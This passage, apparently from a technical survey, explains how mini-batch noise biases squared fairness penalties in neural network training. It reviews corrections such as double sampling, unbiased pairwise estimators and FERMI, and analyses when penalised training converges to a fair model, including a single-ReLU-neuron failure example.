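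An absolute-value penalty has the same problem. Across batches, the fair model in the example has an average absolute gap of about 0.14. A linear penalty avoids this because positive and negative errors cancel. More generally, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, prove that when the penalty is on the distance between two groups' score distributions, the average batch penalty is never below the true one, and for a perfectly fair model it is strictly above unless everyone receives the same score.

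### How the excess changes the model

A constant excess would do no harm, because its gradient would be zero. But the variance depends on the model's weights, and the gradient of the batch penalty (λ/2) ĝ² is on average

λ g ∇g + (λ/2) ∇Var(ĝ)

The first term pushes the gap toward zero, as intended. The second lowers the variance of scores within each group, which is smallest when everyone in the group has the same score.

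The distortion can be large. Suppose 70% of each group will repay, and the network can identify them perfectly. It scores repayers a and defaulters b in both groups, so the true gap is zero whatever a and b are. The best scores are a = 1 and b = 0. But with n people from each group in a batch, the batch penalty adds (λ/n) × 0.21 (a − b)² on average. The table shows the scores that minimise the log loss plus this excess at λ = 100, close to the weight that left a gap of 0.002 in the earlier convex example.

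| People per group in a batch | Score of repayers | Score of defaulters | Correct decisions at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 100% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

With 16 people per group, the lender approves every defaulter, even though the network could have identified them all and the model was fair from the start.

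The distortion depends on λ/n, the penalty weight divided by the batch size. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 cuts the remaining gap, which is about μ/λ, to a tenth. It also multiplies the distortion by ten unless the batch size grows tenfold too.

### Using larger batches

Buyl and colleagues tested how large a batch has to be to estimate a penalty accurately. Using an unfair classifier and a test set of 39,133 people, they computed one of their penalties on batches of many sizes and averaged the results for each size. From about 1,024 people per batch, the average closely matched the penalty on the full set. In very small batches, the penalty was mostly meaningless because some groups were missing. They chose batches of 4,096 for their own training runs.

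But a batch size that works early in training, when the gap is large, can be too small once the gap has nearly closed. With two equal groups and approval rates near 50%, a batch of 1,024 adds about 0.001 to the squared gap. That is small compared with 0.04, the square of a gap of 0.2, but more than twice 0.0004, the square of a gap of 0.02.

*MIFair* (2026), which presents a penalty based on mutual information, still recommends large batches that represent every subgroup. Large networks often need too much memory for this. *FairNVT* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses a common workaround, adding up the gradients from several small batches before each weight update. This makes the updates less noisy, but each small batch still computes its own fairness loss. For a squared penalty, averaging eight batches of 32 therefore leaves the same excess as a single batch of 32. The *FairNVT*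 experiments also compared batches of 256, 128 and 64. With age groups split 77% to 23%, task performance dropped noticeably in the smaller batches, as expected from the variance argument.

Batch size does not always matter this much. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares batches of 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and finds a minor, inconsistent effect on fairness. With larger batches, violations of equalised odds fell on a dataset of celebrity faces and rose on two datasets of skin conditions. The formula predicts a small effect when the fairness term has a low weight. In the example above, a weight of 10 with 16 people per group does not change the best scores. Batch size also affects ordinary training, so varying it alone cannot show how much of a change comes from the penalty.

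### Drawing two independent samples

The gradient of the squared penalty is λ times the gap times the gradient of the gap. If both factors are computed from the same batch, they share the same chance errors. When a batch happens to contain unusually high scorers from group 1, the gap is positive and the training step lowers their scores. When it contains unusually low scorers from group 1, the gap is negative and the step raises their scores. Both errors push scores towards the middle, so they do not cancel across batches.

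The standard cure, double sampling, takes the gap from one batch, A, and the gradient from an independent batch, B:

E[ĝ_A ∇ĝ_B] = E[ĝ_A] E[∇ĝ_B] = g ∇g

For a fair model, the sign of the gap in A is now independent of which people are in B, so the penalty's gradients cancel on average. Kliachkin and colleagues describe an augmented Lagrangian method that works this way, drawing separate samples at each step for the loss, the gradient of the constraints and the values of the constraints.

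Double sampling requires extra data and makes individual steps less reliable. With 16 people per group and approval rates near 50%, the batch gap has a standard deviation of 0.18. If the true gap is 0.05, about 39% of batches have a gap with the wrong sign, and the step then widens the true gap instead of narrowing it. The steps have to be small for these mistakes to average out.

Adding a tolerance δ brings the bias back. The penalty on the excess uses max(0, |ĝ| − δ), and noise often raises |ĝ| above δ even when the true gap is within the tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is 0.05 and the true gap is 0.04, the correct push is zero. But if the batch errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.18, the average push is still 78% as strong as that of a squared penalty with no tolerance.

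Kliachkin and colleagues also tested a method that handles more complicated functions of the data. Stochastic Ghost finds each step by solving a small optimisation problem on a batch, and the solution is biased because it is not a simple average over people. The method corrects the bias in four stages:

1. It solves the problem for a single example.
2. It draws a random whole number N and solves the problem for a batch of 2^(N+1) examples.
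3. It solves the problem for each half of that batch, and subtracts the average of the two answers from the answer for the whole batch.
4. It divides this difference by the probability of having drawn N, and adds it to the answer from the single example.

The difference in the third stage estimates how much the answer changes when the batch doubles. Averaged over N, these changes add up to the full gap between the answer for one example and the answer for an unlimited batch. Some batches are therefore very large, and the loss and constraint values varied more between runs than with the augmented Lagrangian methods.

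### Removing the excess within one batch

A single batch is enough to remove the excess if the estimator averages only products of two different people's scores. The square of a group's average score is the average of all products of two scores in the group, including each score multiplied by itself. Products of different people's scores average to the square of the true mean, while self-products average more by the score variance σ². In a group of n scores, self-products make up 1/n of all products, so they add σ²/n.

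Rychener and colleagues apply this idea to the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between whole distributions of scores. It replaces the product with a function K that measures the similarity of two scores. The batch estimate has three parts:

(average K over pairs of different people in group 1) + (average K over pairs of different people in group 2) − 2 × (average K over pairs with one person from each group)

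If K is the product, this estimates the squared gap in average scores. The experiments instead used a K that compares the groups' full cumulative distributions. This can detect unfairness that comparing averages would miss, such as when two groups have the same average score but different shares of people above the approval threshold.

The estimate can be negative. Suppose K is the product of two scores, and the batch has scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in group 1 and 0.6 and 0.4 in group 2. The within-group terms are 0.09 and 0.24, the cross-group term is 0.50, and the estimate is 0.09 + 0.24 − 0.50 = −0.17. Negative values are necessary because an estimate that could only err upwards would not average to zero for a fair model.

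Each group needs at least two people in the batch. When data arrive as a stream, the method keeps adding people until the batch reaches its target size and has two from each group. This introduces a bias in the ordinary loss because the last person added to an extended batch always comes from the scarce group. Rychener and colleagues correct it by giving the two members of the scarce group half the weight of everyone else in those batches. With a fixed dataset, they draw a set number of people from each group.

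They compared the corrected and uncorrected estimators in otherwise similar training runs, so their evidence is unusually direct. In one experiment, a small network learned a synthetic regression task whose correct answers changed after every 2,000 examples. With a batch size of 4, the uncorrected version stopped improving after about 500 examples, at a relatively high test loss. With a batch size of 50, it kept improving past 4,000 examples, but slowly. The corrected version learned quickly and reached a low loss with a batch size of 4.

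In another experiment they trained a network on 1,413 records from a drug-use dataset and tested it on 472. At each score, they compared the groups' shares of people below that score, and they took the largest difference as the measure of unfairness. Without a penalty, accuracy was at least 80% and unfairness was about 20%, whatever the batch size. With an uncorrected penalty at weight 1, unfairness fell substantially, but the results depended heavily on batch size. With the corrected penalty, accuracy stayed high and unfairness low at almost every batch size.

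The correction compares every pair of people in the batch, so memory use grows with the square of the batch size, though this matters less when batches are small. On the same dataset, another method that used a different penalty and trained on all the data at once achieved almost the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness (0.825 against 0.823 on a summary score) but took 416 seconds instead of 7.

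### Replacing the square with a maximum

A third correction rewrites the square so that the noisy gap is never squared:

g² = max over w of (2wg − w²)

The expression 2wg − w² is largest at w = g, where it equals g². The penalty (λ/2) g² is therefore the maximum over w of λ(wg − w²/2). For any fixed w, the expression is linear in g, so a batch estimate of it is unbiased. Each training step moves the network's weights to lower the loss plus λwĝ, where ĝ is the batch estimate of g, and moves w to raise the penalty expression. *Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation* (2020), which concerns the long-run behaviour of random processes, uses this identity to avoid double sampling in a penalty on an average that should equal 1. It adds only a single number, w.

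The update of w turns out to be a running average. The slope of the penalty expression in w is λ(ĝ − w), so a step upwards moves w part of the way towards the latest batch gap:

new w = (1 − α) × old w + α × ĝ

where α is the size of the step. The network's push then uses the old w, which comes from earlier batches, and the gradient from the current batch. This is close to double sampling, with past batches in place of a second one.

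With α = 0.1 and a model that barely changes between steps, the standard deviation of w is about 0.04, compared with 0.18 for a single batch. However, w lags behind changes in the true gap. Ten steps after a sudden change, the old gap still has 35% of the weight in w, so the penalty gradient for a fast-changing model is based on an outdated gap. A smaller α reduces the noise further but lengthens the delay.

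Running averages can also handle penalties that are not squares. *Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* treats a fairness penalty as a fixed outer function applied to the expected losses of the groups. The penalty is λ times the largest absolute difference between a group's loss and the overall loss. A method of this type uses momentum to combine the group losses from the current batch with information from earlier batches, then applies the outer function to the tracked values.

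### FERMI and many groups

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, extended the idea to any number of groups and outcomes in a method called FERMI. Their penalty, exponential Rényi mutual information, measures how far decisions depend on group membership. Let p(j) be the share of people who receive decision j, p(r) the share who belong to group r, and p(j, r) the share for whom both are true. The penalty is

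sum over all j and r of p(j, r)² / (p(j) p(r)), minus 1

FERMI's penalty is zero exactly when the decision is independent of the group, which is demographic parity. With two groups and yes/no decisions, it equals the squared approval gap multiplied by a factor that depends on the group sizes and the overall approval rate. For the lender in the first example, whose approval rates were 62% and 36% in two equal groups, the factor is almost exactly 1 and the penalty is 0.068, or 0.26². The penalty is thus closely related to the ordinary squared penalty and has the same bias in small batches.

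To remove the bias, Lowy and colleagues rewrite each term of the sum as a maximum:

p(j, r)² / (p(j) p(r)) = max over w of (2w p(j, r) / √p(r) − w² p(j))

Here p(j, r) and p(j) are averages over people. The group share p(r) does not depend on the model, so the method computes it once from the full dataset. For a fixed w, one person is therefore enough for an unbiased estimate. The values of w form a matrix W with one entry for each pair of group and decision. FERMI starts with W at zero. At each step, it uses one small batch to move the network's weights down the gradient of the loss plus the penalty and W up the gradient of the penalty. Lowy and colleagues prove that the method converges with any batch size.

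Their first small-batch experiment used the Adult dataset, where a logistic regression model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year and the groups are men and women. They compared FERMI with three other penalty methods at batch sizes from 1 to 64, and with a crude baseline that increases fairness by discarding information: it replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common label. With one person per batch, none of the other three methods beat the baseline. FERMI had the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy at every batch size, and with four people per batch it nearly matched its own results on the full dataset.

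In a second test on Adult, they deleted 90% of the gender entries at random, leaving about 3,000 people with a known gender. FERMI did slightly worse than with complete data, while the other methods barely beat the crude baseline.

They then trained a neural network to detect toxic comments, and measured the gap in false positive rates between comments related to Christians and those related to Muslims or Jews. FERMI and an earlier method called MinDiff performed about equally with batches of 128, but FERMI was better with batches of 16.

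Another experiment used images of digits that were coloured in the training set and black and white in the test set. The researchers treated colour as the group, so the penalty discouraged the network from relying on it. Without a penalty, the test error was about 80%. Small batches raised the error of three rival methods by 10 to 20 percentage points. At a batch size of 64, FERMI's error was more than 20 points lower than theirs, and it also beat their results with batches of over 1,000.

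The experiments with many groups used a dataset on crime in American communities, with three possible predictions and up to 18 yes/no attributes, which define as many as 262,144 groups. At a fixed level of unfairness, FERMI had the lowest test error, and its lead grew with the number of attributes. The matrix W also grows with the number of attributes, reaching 786,432 entries with all 18.

These results do not isolate the effect of unbiased gradients. FERMI also beat the other methods when all of them used the full dataset, where batches cause no distortion, and Lowy and colleagues leave the reason open. FERMI's widening lead in small batches is better evidence that unbiased gradients help. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) supports this, reporting that at batch sizes of 2 and 8 on Adult, FERMI and the paper's own unbiased variant held up while the other methods lost performance.

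### Balancing the groups in each batch

A simpler measure is to draw equal numbers from each group, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. In the variance formula, most of the noise comes from the smaller group, so it helps to include more of its members in each batch. If group 2 makes up 10% of the data, a random batch of 32 has about three of its members, and with 50% approval rates the variance is 0.25/3 + 0.25/29 = 0.092. With 16 people from each group it is 0.031, about a third as much. Balancing also rules out batches with nobody from group 2, which make up about 3% of random batches of this size.

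Balanced batches distort the ordinary loss. Group 2 makes up half of each batch instead of a tenth, so training minimises a different average unless it weights each person's loss, by 0.2 in group 2 and 1.8 in group 1. The weights restore the right average but make it noisier, because each batch has 16 people from group 1 instead of 29. Training also uses each member of group 2 nine times for every pass through group 1, which makes them easier to memorise. Kliachkin and colleagues draw a separate sample for the constraints, with equal numbers from each group, which avoids the reweighting but takes more computation.

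*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) tested balancing with several fairness penalties on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. The results support a theory that unequal group sizes make fairness carry over less well to new data.

*FairBatch* (2020) changes the mix of groups in the batches to make the model fairer, without any penalty. It therefore relies on the distortion that other methods correct by reweighting. On COMPAS, the method reduced the equal opportunity gap of a logistic regression model from 0.239 to 0.022, while accuracy stayed at 68.1%. On synthetic data, the gap fell from 0.115 to 0.012, but accuracy dropped from 88.5% to 85.5%.

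### When noise makes a constraint stricter

Batch noise also affects methods that keep the constraint, if they pass it through a curved function. Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, analyse the effect for a method that replaces a constraint c ≤ 0 with p φ(c/p) ≤ 0. For a cap on the gap, c is g − δ. The function φ is convex, and p is a positive penalty parameter, with smaller values making the penalty stronger. Near the limit and above it, the new expression is

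c + c²/(2p)

which is a linear term plus a squared penalty with weight 1/p. Without noise, the two constraints are equivalent. With batches, the squared part picks up the variance of the estimate, so the average of the expression is too high and the model must satisfy a stricter condition than the stated one. Bosák and colleagues prove that any model that meets the stricter condition also meets the original constraint, and that the excess is at most

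Var / (2Bp)

where Var is the variance of the constraint for a single draw and B is the number of draws in a batch.

Suppose each draw takes one person from each group, approval rates are near 50% and B = 16. The variance is 0.5 per draw, so the bound is 0.016 at p = 1, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the method in effect enforces a limit of about 0.034. At p = 0.1 the bound is 0.16, about three times the tolerance.

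Older penalty-barrier methods, designed for exact data, drive p towards zero during training. With mini-batches the bound would then grow without limit, so Bosák and colleagues stop p from falling below a fixed floor. They suggest lowering the floor when the constraints are hard to satisfy, since the extra strictness pushes the model harder towards the permitted region. However, the stricter condition may exclude models with a lower loss that the original constraint would have allowed. It also favours models whose scores vary little, because they have less variance to add, so it still pushes scores towards equality, though less strongly.

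## When does penalised training converge to a fair model?

Penalised training usually converges, and it converges to a fair model if the penalty weight is large and the gap between groups still responds to changes in the network's weights where training stops. Theorems prove convergence under mild conditions, but those that also prove a small gap have to assume that the gap responds in this way. This assumption can fail for networks, and researchers have built a single-neuron example in which no penalty weight has any effect.

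### Convergence at a fixed weight

With λ fixed, penalised training minimises one ordinary function,

F(θ) = f(θ) + (λ/2) g(θ)²

so the standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent applies. It needs F to have a lower limit, and its gradient to change by at most L for each unit of distance that the weights move. The mini-batch gradient must also equal the full gradient on average, with variance at most σ². That holds only if training corrects the mini-batch bias. Without a correction, training converges on the distorted objective instead.

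If the step size η is at most 1/L, one step lowers F on average by at least

(η/2) ‖∇F‖² − (η²/2) Lσ²

where ‖∇F‖ is the length of the gradient. F can fall by at most Δ, the difference between its starting value and its lower limit, so large gradients cannot persist. Adding up T steps gives

average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηLσ²

With the best choice of η, the right side is 2√(2ΔLσ²/T). Reducing the typical gradient length to ε therefore takes at most about 8ΔLσ²/ε⁴ steps, and halving ε multiplies this bound by 16.

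The penalty weight can raise all three constants. The penalty adds curvature in proportion to λ, so L grows with λ. Batch noise in the penalty's gradient is also proportional to λ, so its variance grows with λ². If the starting model has a gap, Δ also grows with λ because it includes (λ/2)g². Raising λ from 10 to 100 can therefore multiply the bound on the number of steps by 10,000. Actual training is often much faster than such a bound, but the bound is consistent with the convex example, where a heavier weight forced smaller steps.

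### From a small gradient to a small gap

The analysis so far concerns the gradient of F, which is ∇f + λg∇g. If its length is at most ε, then, as in Yang and colleagues' argument, the penalty's part can exceed the loss's part by at most ε, so

|g| ≤ (‖∇f‖ + ε) / (λ‖∇g‖)

Suppose the loss gradient has length 0.3, ε is 0.01 and λ is 100. If the gradient of the gap has length 1, the gap is at most 0.0031. If that gradient has length 0.01, the gap may be as large as 0.31. If it has length 0.001, the upper bound is 3.1, which gives no information because a gap in approval rates cannot exceed 1.

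Longer training shrinks ε but not ‖∇f‖, which need not be zero at a stationary point of F, so further training cannot narrow the gap much once ε is small. Proving that the gap is small requires a large λ and a lower bound on ‖∇g‖. Optimisation theorists call this bound a regularity condition, or constraint qualification. For a single constraint, a simple version is that ‖∇g‖ is at least some fixed ν > 0 at every model that training might reach.

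Several constraints need a stronger condition, because their gradients can cancel. Suppose a model has a true positive gap and a false positive gap, both 0.1, and every change that narrows one widens the other equally. The gradients of the two gaps are then opposite, so the penalty's gradient, λ(0.1∇g₁ + 0.1∇g₂), is zero for every λ. The usual condition therefore requires every combination a₁∇g₁ + a₂∇g₂ + … to have length at least ν whenever the squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

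Some ways of writing a fairness requirement always make the constraint gradients linearly dependent. If each of m groups must have exactly the average loss of all groups, the m deviations from that average always sum to zero, and so do their gradients. This redundancy does not weaken a squared penalty, because the deviations have no component in the redundant direction, but theorems that require linearly independent gradients do not apply. Dropping one of the m constraints removes the redundancy without changing the requirement.

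### Infeasible stationary points

An infeasible stationary point is a model that violates the constraint but from which no small change reduces the violation. With a squared penalty, training stops there if the loss gradient is also zero. Training got stuck in a similar way in the cosine example at x = π/2, where the gap was flat and x could not move past the edge of the allowed interval.

If a fairness constraint is convex and some model satisfies it with room to spare, the constraint's gradient cannot be zero at a model that violates it. Suppose one model exceeds the tolerance δ by v, and a second model, at distance D in weight space, is below it by s. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the gradient at the first model must have length at least (v + s)/D. A model that gives everyone the same score has no gap, so it is below the tolerance by the full δ, and it would provide this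 guarantee for any constraint on a gap in scores if that constraint were convex. In a network the constraint is not convex, and the existence of a fair model elsewhere does not help training find it.

Even a smooth network can come very close to a trap. Suppose everyone in group 1 repays and nobody in group 2 does, and the groups are the same size. The network gives group 1 a score s and group 2 a score 1 − s, with s = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the one quantity that training adjusts. The gap in average scores is 2s − 1, and the slope of the penalised loss is

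(1 − s) × (2λs(2s − 1) − 1)

At λ = 100 the lowest point is at s = 0.505, where the gap is 0.01. If an engineer first trains the network without a penalty until s = 0.99999 and then adds the penalty, the gap is almost 1, but the slope is only 0.002 because the factor 1 − s flattens both the loss and the penalty. This slope is small enough that the model counts as converged under a theorem with ε = 0.01. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs about 5,000 steps to leave the region.

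### What FERMI's theorem covers

FERMI rewrites its fairness penalty as a maximum so that small batches give unbiased gradients. Lowy and colleagues prove that it reaches a point where the gradient of the penalised objective has expected length at most ε, using on the order of 1/ε⁵ gradient evaluations, each on one person. They assume that the loss and the predicted probabilities change smoothly with the weights, at limited rates. They also assume that every group appears in the data and that every possible decision keeps at least a fixed share of the total probability throughout training.

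Larger batches, of order 1/ε², reduce the total number of evaluations to order 1/ε⁴. Without the assumption about decision shares, the method still converges, but the number of evaluations rises to order 1/ε⁸. Halving ε then takes 256 times as many evaluations, compared with 32 times under the main theorem. The theorem's guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the steps of the run, so it does not cover the last step in particular.

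In the detailed version of the theorem, the smoothness constant grows in proportion to λ, and the bound on the gradient variance grows with λ². For large λ, the total count again grows as fast as λ⁴. A very small λ also increases the count, because the auxiliary matrix W, which has to track the penalty's maximum, is then driven only weakly towards the right values.

None of this limits the size of the group gap. Lowy and colleagues prove that no group's approval rate can differ from the overall rate by more than the square root of their penalty divided by the smallest group's share of the population. For two equal groups, a penalty of 0.00016 would guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. But the convergence theorem guarantees only that the gradient of the total objective is small, and the penalty can still be large. In the example above, with groups of equal size and an overall approval rate of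 one half, FERMI's penalty is g², and λ = 50 in their notation gives the same objective. Every assumption of the theorem holds in the neighbourhood of s = 0.99999, and a model with a gap of almost 1 still meets its standard for convergence. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their claim to reach any chosen trade-off is accurate only to the extent that a near-stationary point is also a near-minimum.

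### Raising the weight during training

A fixed weight leaves a gap of about μ/λ even when optimisation succeeds, so classical penalty methods raise λ towards infinity. They minimise the objective at one weight, use the result as the starting point for a larger weight, and repeat. Stochastic versions for neural networks and similar models usually have a single loop, which raises λ a little at every step and shrinks the step size to match the growing curvature.

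In *A Fletcher's Augmented Lagrangian-Based Stochastic First-Order Method for Nonconvex Equality-Constrained Optimization*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran one such method, by Alacaoglu and Wright, as a baseline. On one dataset, the penalty weight at step k was 8k^0.4, and the step size was 0.75 divided by the product of that weight and (k + 1)^0.35. Between steps 100 and 10,000, the penalty weight rises from about 50 to 318, while the step size falls from about 0.003 to 0.00009. The model was a linear classifier with 123 weights and a non-convex loss. The constraint required that a minority group, 1,561 of 16,281 people, receive at least 30% of the total predicted approvals. The baseline and the three methods compared with it all met the constraint in the end.

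A rising weight does not remove the need for the regularity condition. The limit on |g| can be written as

|g| ‖∇g‖ ≤ (‖∇f‖ + ε)/λ

and as λ grows the right side goes to zero. So either the gap vanishes or its gradient does. A run that converges therefore ends at a fair model or at an infeasible stationary point, and the schedule alone does not determine which.

Starting with a small weight can make training more likely to converge to an infeasible point. In the cosine example, a squared penalty on the excess with a weight of 4 leads training to the infeasible end, where the penalty has zero slope, so raising the weight later does not move training away from it. Starting with λ = 20 avoids this from most starting points, but a large weight slows training.

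Recent theory gives rates for reaching an ε-KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), a model that is both nearly feasible and nearly optimal to first order. In expectation, its constraint violation and the length of ∇f + μ∇g, for a suitable multiplier μ, are both at most ε. This guarantee is much stronger than FERMI's because it also bounds the gap. In their review, Cui and colleagues describe three single-loop methods: one by Alacaoglu and Wright (2024), a two-phase method by Cui, Wang and Xiao from their own group (2025), and one by Liu and Xu (2025) that uses an unsquared penalty.

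| Method | Penalty | Samples needed, up to constants | Condition on the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alacaoglu and Wright | Smooth, with a changing weight | 1/ε⁵, times logarithms | Gradients do not vanish or cancel |
| Cui, Wang and Xiao | Smooth, with constant settings | 1/ε⁵ | Gradients do not vanish or cancel |
| Liu and Xu | Unsquared | 1/ε⁴ for gradients, 1/ε⁶ for constraint values | A uniform form of "some model satisfies the constraints with room to spare" |
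| Cui and colleagues | Squared, plus a multiplier computed from the gradients | 1/ε³ | Gradients do not vanish or cancel, and second derivatives change at a limited rate |

The methods with smooth penalties are slow partly because they need a penalty weight λ of order 1/ε, which inflates the constants in the analysis. A direct calculation for stochastic gradient descent gives an even worse result, a count that grows as λ⁴/ε⁴, or 1/ε⁸ when λ = 1/ε. The faster methods reduce this count mainly by reusing information from earlier batches to reduce noise.

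Cui and colleagues avoid the large weight with an idea that Roger Fletcher published in 1970. They use an augmented Lagrangian, but do not update its multiplier as a separate variable. They compute it at each step as the number that best cancels the loss gradient against the constraint gradient, which for one constraint is

μ(θ) = −(∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²

A finite penalty weight is then enough. But the formula divides by ‖∇g‖², so it breaks down where the regularity condition fails. The lower limit ν also enters the smoothness constant, in one term as 1/ν⁶, so halving ν can multiply that term by 64. The 1/ε³ rate omits this factor. In their fairness experiments, the researchers multiplied the theorem's step size by 175 on one dataset and by 320 on the other, so the runs did not meet the proof's conditions.

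A rising penalty can also avoid some bad solutions that multiplier methods converge to. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints*, study problems in which one set of variables minimises an objective while another maximises it under constraints. They prove that, as the penalty weight goes to infinity, the near-stationary points of the penalised problems approach points that satisfy conditions stricter than the usual first-order ones. In a small test problem, three methods that treat the multiplier as an extra variable converged from some starting points to a solution that satisfied the first-order conditions but was not a local minimum. The penalty method reached the true solution from every starting point on a grid. However, Cao and colleagues assume that the constraints are convex in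 the constrained variables, and a fairness constraint is not convex in a network's weights.

### A single neuron that never moves

Many networks use ReLU neurons, like those in the two-neuron example. Their output has a kink at zero, so theorems that require smooth functions do not cover these networks. The constraint is also an average over people, which training can only estimate from samples. Kliachkin and colleagues compared the assumptions behind recent constrained methods and found that most require constraints that can be computed exactly. Of the methods that allow sampled constraints, only three handle inequalities, and one of those has a proof only for linear constraints. All but one of the methods they list require a smooth loss. The exception, the switching subgradient method, requires the loss and the constraints to be weakly convex, meaning that they become convex when a large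 enough multiple of ‖θ‖² is added.

Plain stochastic gradient descent on a fixed objective has a convergence guarantee that covers functions with kinks of the kind that networks produce. The guarantee therefore applies to penalised training of ReLU networks, but it does not show that the resulting model is fair.

Bosák and colleagues show how far apart the two can be. Their model is one ReLU neuron with a weight w and a bias b. It receives the input 1 for each of 1,000 examples, so its output is always the positive part of x = w + b. The correct answer is 1 for 100 examples and 0 for the rest, and the loss is the average squared error. The constraint limits the average squared error in a subgroup of 20 examples, 15 of which have the answer 1, to at most 0.25. (This caps the loss of one group, not the gap between two, but the mechanism is the same.) For x ≥ 0, the loss and the excess over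 the cap are

f = x² − 0.2x + 0.1

c = x² − 1.5x + 0.5

The excess equals (x − 0.5)(x − 1), so the model is feasible for x between 0.5 and 1. The solution is x = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 and the multiplier is 1.6.

For x < 0 the neuron outputs 0 for every example, so the loss is 0.1 and the excess is 0.5 regardless of x, and the gradients of the loss and the constraint are zero on every batch. Bosák and colleagues prove that their own penalty-barrier method, a smoothed augmented Lagrangian method and the switching subgradient method all stay at their starting point. The multipliers rise because the constraint is still violated on the batches, but they only scale the constraint's gradient, which is zero. The distance to the nearest feasible model is 0.5 − x, which grows without bound as x decreases.

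A fixed penalty does no better from such a start. The gradient of the squared penalty (λ/2) max(0, c)² is λc∇c, which is also zero for every λ. The proof covers every method whose step is zero whenever the batch gradients of the loss and the constraint are both zero, including penalised stochastic gradient descent without momentum.

If x starts above 0 and the steps are small enough, a penalty works as the earlier sections predict. For x above 0, the penalised loss has a single minimum, at x = 0.379 for λ = 10 and x = 0.474 for λ = 100. The excess at these points is 0.075 and 0.014, while the rule μ/λ predicts 0.16 and 0.016. But a large λ can move x into the dead region. With a start at x = 2 and a step size of 0.01, the first step at λ = 10 moves x to 1.17, and training goes on to reach the minimum. At λ = 100 the first step moves x to −5.6, where it stays.

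A practitioner could not detect the failure from the loss alone, because the loss in the dead region is 0.1 and the lowest possible unconstrained loss is 0.09, at x = 0.1. In this example, a bad stationary point therefore makes little difference to a user with no cap to meet, but a lender who must meet the cap has a subgroup error three times the permitted level.

This is unlikely in a wide layer. If w and b start at random values that are symmetric around zero, a single neuron is dead half the time, but the chance that all 64 neurons in a layer are dead is about 1 in 10¹⁹ if their starting values are independent. A smooth substitute for ReLU would also make it possible to escape. With log(1 + e^x), for example, training with a step size of 0.1 escapes from x = −10 after about 14,000 steps at λ = 10 and about 1,500 at λ = 100. The example is therefore a poor guide to how large networks behave,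 but it shows that any general theorem would be false unless it excluded the simplest possible ReLU model.

Weak convexity does exclude it. At x = 0 the slope of the loss drops from 0 to −0.2, and the slope of the constraint drops from 0 to −1.5. Adding a multiple of x² changes slopes only gradually, so no multiple, however large, can remove these drops and make the functions convex.

### A partial theorem for networks with kinks

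Bosák and colleagues replace weak convexity with assumptions that do cover their example. The loss and the constraint may have kinks but may not change infinitely fast, and they must be "tame", a technical condition that holds for functions built from the usual components of networks. The weights must stay within a bounded region during training, and the multipliers have an upper limit. The updates to the multipliers and the penalty parameters must also shrink fast enough that the total movement of these quantities is finite.

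Under these conditions, the multipliers and penalty parameters settle at fixed values, the value of the combined objective converges, and every limit point of the weights is a stationary point of that objective. This stationarity is slightly weak because each batch can use its own choice of slope at a kink. It also applies to the stricter constraint that mini-batch noise creates, not to the original one.

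The theorem does not show that the final model meets the constraint, or that the multiplier is zero when the constraint is met with room to spare. This is because the schedule stops the multipliers whether or not the model is fair by then. Once the multipliers and penalty parameters stop changing, the method is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed objective, and the proof relies on known results for that case. So for networks with kinks, the guarantee for this constrained method is of the same kind as the guarantee for a fixed penalty, and the neuron stuck at x < 0 satisfies it. Bosák and colleagues also used a different schedule in their experiments from the one in the proof.

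### Starting from a fair model

The starting point decides the outcome in the single-neuron example, and it offers a way to prove fairness without any regularity condition. Suppose training starts from a network that gives everyone a score of 0.5. Its gap is zero and its log loss is 0.693, so F starts at 0.693 for every λ. Gradient descent on the full dataset, with step sizes below 1/L, never raises F. The log loss is never negative, so at every later step

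(λ/2) g² ≤ 0.693

and therefore |g| ≤ 1.18/√λ. At λ = 100 the gap in average scores on the training data cannot exceed 0.118, and a guarantee of 0.05 takes a weight of about 555. Setting the weights of the output layer to zero produces such a start, and training can usually move away from it, because the gradient for that layer is generally not zero.

This limit is much looser than μ/λ, and it applies only to fairness, so the network may still end up with a poor loss. With mini-batches, each step can raise F by as much as η²Lσ²/2 on average, so the guarantee holds only approximately, and only if the steps are small. The argument is also of little use to an engineer who adds a penalty to a network that is already accurate but unfair. If that network has a loss of 0.4 and a gap of 0.26, the same argument at λ = 100 shows only that the gap will not rise above 0.275.

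## How is the penalty weight chosen?

Engineers mostly choose the penalty weight by trial. They train several networks with different penalty weights, measure each network's group gap on people left out of the training data, and keep one whose gap and accuracy they can accept. Each trial is usually a full training run, so search procedures differ mainly in how many runs they take. For some simpler models, a short calculation converts the largest acceptable gap into a penalty weight, but this doesn't work for deep networks. Methods that keep the constraint instead of replacing it with a penalty don't require a search for the weight, though they have their own settings to tune.

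### Why a good weight rarely transfers

A tolerance of 0.05 on approval rates lets the two rates differ by up to five percentage points, which a regulator or an applicant can understand and check. A penalty weight is harder to interpret. With a squared penalty and a weight of 30, a gap of 0.05 adds as much to the training objective as a rise of 0.0375 in the average log loss, and few people outside the training team could say whether that is strict or lenient.

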